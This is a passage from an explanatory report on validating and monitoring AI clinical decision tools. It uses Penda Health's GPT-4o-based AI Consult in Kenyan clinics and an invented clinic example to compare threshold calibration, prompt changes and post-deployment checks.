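Local validation should not replace external validation altogether. According to *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, local validation may be enough for software used at one institution, but software for wider use should be tested across institutions. A small clinic deciding what to buy has no local results yet, so it depends on tests from elsewhere. *From bedside to bench* agrees that no tool is ever fully validated, but notes that validation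 after deployment has its own difficulties.

A more practical objection is that this testing needs many labelled cases. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that it takes about 200 cases per language to detect an error rate of 20% when the normal rate is 10%, and about 800 to detect a rate of 15%. To measure both false alarms and misses in eleven languages, a company would need 4,400 labelled cases to detect the larger difference and 17,600 to detect the smaller one. That would cover only one kind of harm and one version of the model. TB calibration studies have the same problem.

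If every site ran its own full study, many would repeat one another's work. Similar TB sites can share a calibration study instead. Users of language models could likewise share test cases, then each run a smaller local check on whatever differs at their site, such as the patients, the prompt and how staff use the answers.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool sends each patient's notes to a language model, GPT-4o, and shows the clinician a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow gives advice the clinician may ignore, and red interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges the alert.

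*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adjusted the tool. At first it gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule. Penda also stopped it from requesting tests the clinics could not do, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. These changes served the same purpose as calibrating a CAD threshold, but Penda made them by editing the instructions and examples in the prompt, with no single number to raise or lower.

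Half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics then received access to the tool, while it ran in silent mode for the others. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and independent physicians rated 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had access. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

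These gains depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians with access left 35–40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as clinicians who never saw the alerts. After Penda made the tool faster and coached its staff, the share fell to 20% in the group with access and stayed around 40% in the group without it. A test of GPT-4o on stored records could not have predicted this, which supports Youssef and colleagues' point about how staff respond.

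A later randomised trial found no clear benefit for patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. An expert panel did rate the clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool.

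The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients, so a single clinic cannot validate a tool like this by measuring its effect on patients. The clinics in the trial averaged fewer than 600 patients each, which made their individual results very uncertain. They all belonged to one private urban network, so the trial does not show how the tool would perform in a rural or public clinic.

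### Misses behind a green signal

A green signal from AI Consult is like a CAD score below the threshold, in that neither gives anyone a particular reason to look at the case again. But Korom and colleagues had physicians rate a random sample of visits, regardless of signal colour. This avoids partial verification and provides a rare measurement of what a language model misses.

| Final signal for that part of the visit | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in ordering tests |
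|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The signals clearly carried information about diagnosis and treatment, although raters still found an error in a third of the treatment plans with a green signal. For ordering tests, the signal made no detectable difference. A clinic that reviewed only its red alerts could not have discovered either fact. The safety review in the later trial looked only at red alerts, so it could not show what the model had overlooked. Its panel judged 4.2% of 1,000 pieces of advice to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

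Silent mode also helped Penda interpret a change over time. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. In the silent group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Those who saw the alerts had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes. Without the silent group, a manager might have suspected that the model was becoming less sensitive.

### When the model changes

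An update to CAD software can change its scores enough to triple the number of cases missed at the old threshold. A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can also change it without customers noticing. Customers can partly protect themselves through version pinning, which means requesting one dated version of the model instead of whichever version the company currently offers under the same name. They also have to keep the prompt and settings fixed. Akhtar and colleagues found, using TB images, that rewording the prompt can change how well a model ranks patients.

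The Kenyan trial did much of this. Agweyu and colleagues kept the prompt under version control and published it with the model's settings. They name the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began earlier, on 22 April. The date may be a mistake, or the model may have changed during the trial. Either way, it is unclear which version the first patients' clinicians used, so even a careful study can easily leave this information out.

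Customers can pin a model version only until the company retires it, and they may want a better model before then. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy. Each switch creates a new system to test, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

Retesting a language model is also harder than rerunning stored X-rays through CAD, because a new model will write new advice about a stored patient record, and someone has to judge that advice.

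Another language model could do some of the judging. In Korom and colleagues' study, two OpenAI models agreed with physicians about clinical errors in patients' histories slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another. But ratings by one of the models, GPT-4.1, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed 13%. An automated judge may therefore be useful for spotting a sudden change but less reliable for measuring its size.

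### Legal duties after release

The law could require some of this monitoring. The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and requires organisations that use these systems to monitor their operation. Separately, developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build on them. European medical device rules also require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

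These duties apply only if a product falls into the right legal category, which is often harder to determine for a general-purpose tool than for CAD. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult did not fall under its authority, according to Agweyu and colleagues, even though the tool comments on diagnoses and prescriptions. An ethics committee and a safety board oversaw the trial, but only as research.

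Even where monitoring is compulsory, an average can hide a system's poor results for some groups. The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act already require online platforms to assess certain risks. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to insist that these assessments report results for each language a service's users speak.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The TB software does one narrow job, and a laboratory can check it. AI Consult is also a medical tool that flags problems for a human to follow up, but it differs from CAD in almost every part that threshold calibration relies on:

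| | CAD | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One frontal chest X-ray | Notes, vital signs, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions |
| Output | One score | A colour, a reason and a suggested action |
| What sets the cut-off | A number | Instructions and examples in the prompt |
| How to check the answer | Xpert or culture | Physicians' opinions, or whether patients recover |

The lack of a laboratory test matters most. Xpert and culture make mistakes, but they are far more consistent than physicians' opinions of a whole visit. In Korom and colleagues' study, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Judging from the published figures, raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits, so two people guessing at that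 rate would agree about 50% of the time. The physicians agreed about 61% of the time.

Reviews of the same tool can reach very different conclusions. Penda's own team checked 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the second version came out. The panel found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of them, and in 67 cases that advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. If the true rate had been 7.8% in both reviews, the chance of Penda's team finding none would have been about one in 3,000, so the reviews must have differed in their cases, their reviewers or what they counted as harmful.

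People also disagree about the correct labels outside medicine. In the hate speech tests, native French speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful. Nobody can set a French threshold to give 90% sensitivity until people agree on which sentences the system should flag.

Even when physicians' ratings are unreliable, a randomised comparison can show which group did better if the physicians do not know who had the tool, because their mistakes then affect both groups. Random mistakes will usually make the difference look smaller than it is. But unreliable ratings cannot provide a trustworthy estimate of how many errors the tool misses, which is needed to set a threshold.

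Patients' recovery is a more objective measure, but many things besides the tool affect it. Agweyu and colleagues also say it is unclear which main outcome suits a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care. For TB screening, the number of confirmed cases is an obvious choice.

### A yes-or-no question at two clinics

The methods from TB screening carry over much better when a general-purpose model has one narrow job with a checkable answer. In this invented example, two clinics use the same language model to find notes that mention a drug allergy, so that staff can add the allergy to the patient's record. The question is always the same, and a nurse who reads the note can nearly always answer it. The clinics use the model's probability for the answer "yes" as a score and flag notes that score 0.5 or more.

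Clinic A writes its notes in full sentences, while clinic B uses many local abbreviations. Nurses at each clinic read 1,000 notes without seeing the model's answers. At each clinic, 100 of these notes mention an allergy.

| Clinic and prompt | Threshold | Allergies found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original prompt | 0.5 | 90 | 90 |
| B, original prompt | 0.5 | 70 | 45 |
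| B, original prompt | 0.3 | 90 | 108 |
| B, told to say yes when in doubt | 0.5 | 90 | 135 |
| B, given a list of abbreviations | 0.5 | 90 | 54 |

With the original prompt and threshold, the model finds 70% of the allergies at clinic B and 90% at clinic A. Lowering clinic B's threshold to 0.3 closes that gap. Specificity is then 88% at B and 90% at A, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the problem was therefore the threshold, and clinic B does not need a different model.

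Someone at clinic B might instead have told the model to say yes when in doubt. This would also raise sensitivity from 70% to 90%, but it would cause 27 more false alarms than lowering the threshold. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which tests ways to reduce false alarms in models that look for dangers on building sites, counts a change as an improvement only if it gives higher specificity than a threshold change would at the same sensitivity. By that rule, the list of abbreviations is an improvement and the instruction to say yes when in doubt is not, although the clinic should confirm this on new notes.

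To find out whether the model starts missing more allergies, clinic B needs to check a random sample of unflagged notes. Suppose the clinic produces 10,000 notes a month, 1,000 of which mention an allergy, and the model keeps a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 88%. About 8,000 notes will go unflagged, including 100 that mention an allergy. A nurse who reads 300 of the unflagged notes should find about four missed allergies, or about nine if sensitivity falls to 75%. Reading 300 notes at one minute each takes five hours a month, which is far cheaper than the thousands of laboratory tests that some TB programmes would need.

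The clinics can also rerun their 2,000 labelled notes whenever the model or the prompt changes, without anyone judging the answers again. They would lose this advantage if they asked the model whether each patient had received the right treatment, because their nurses and doctors would first have to agree on the right answers. The Kenyan ratings suggest that they would often disagree.
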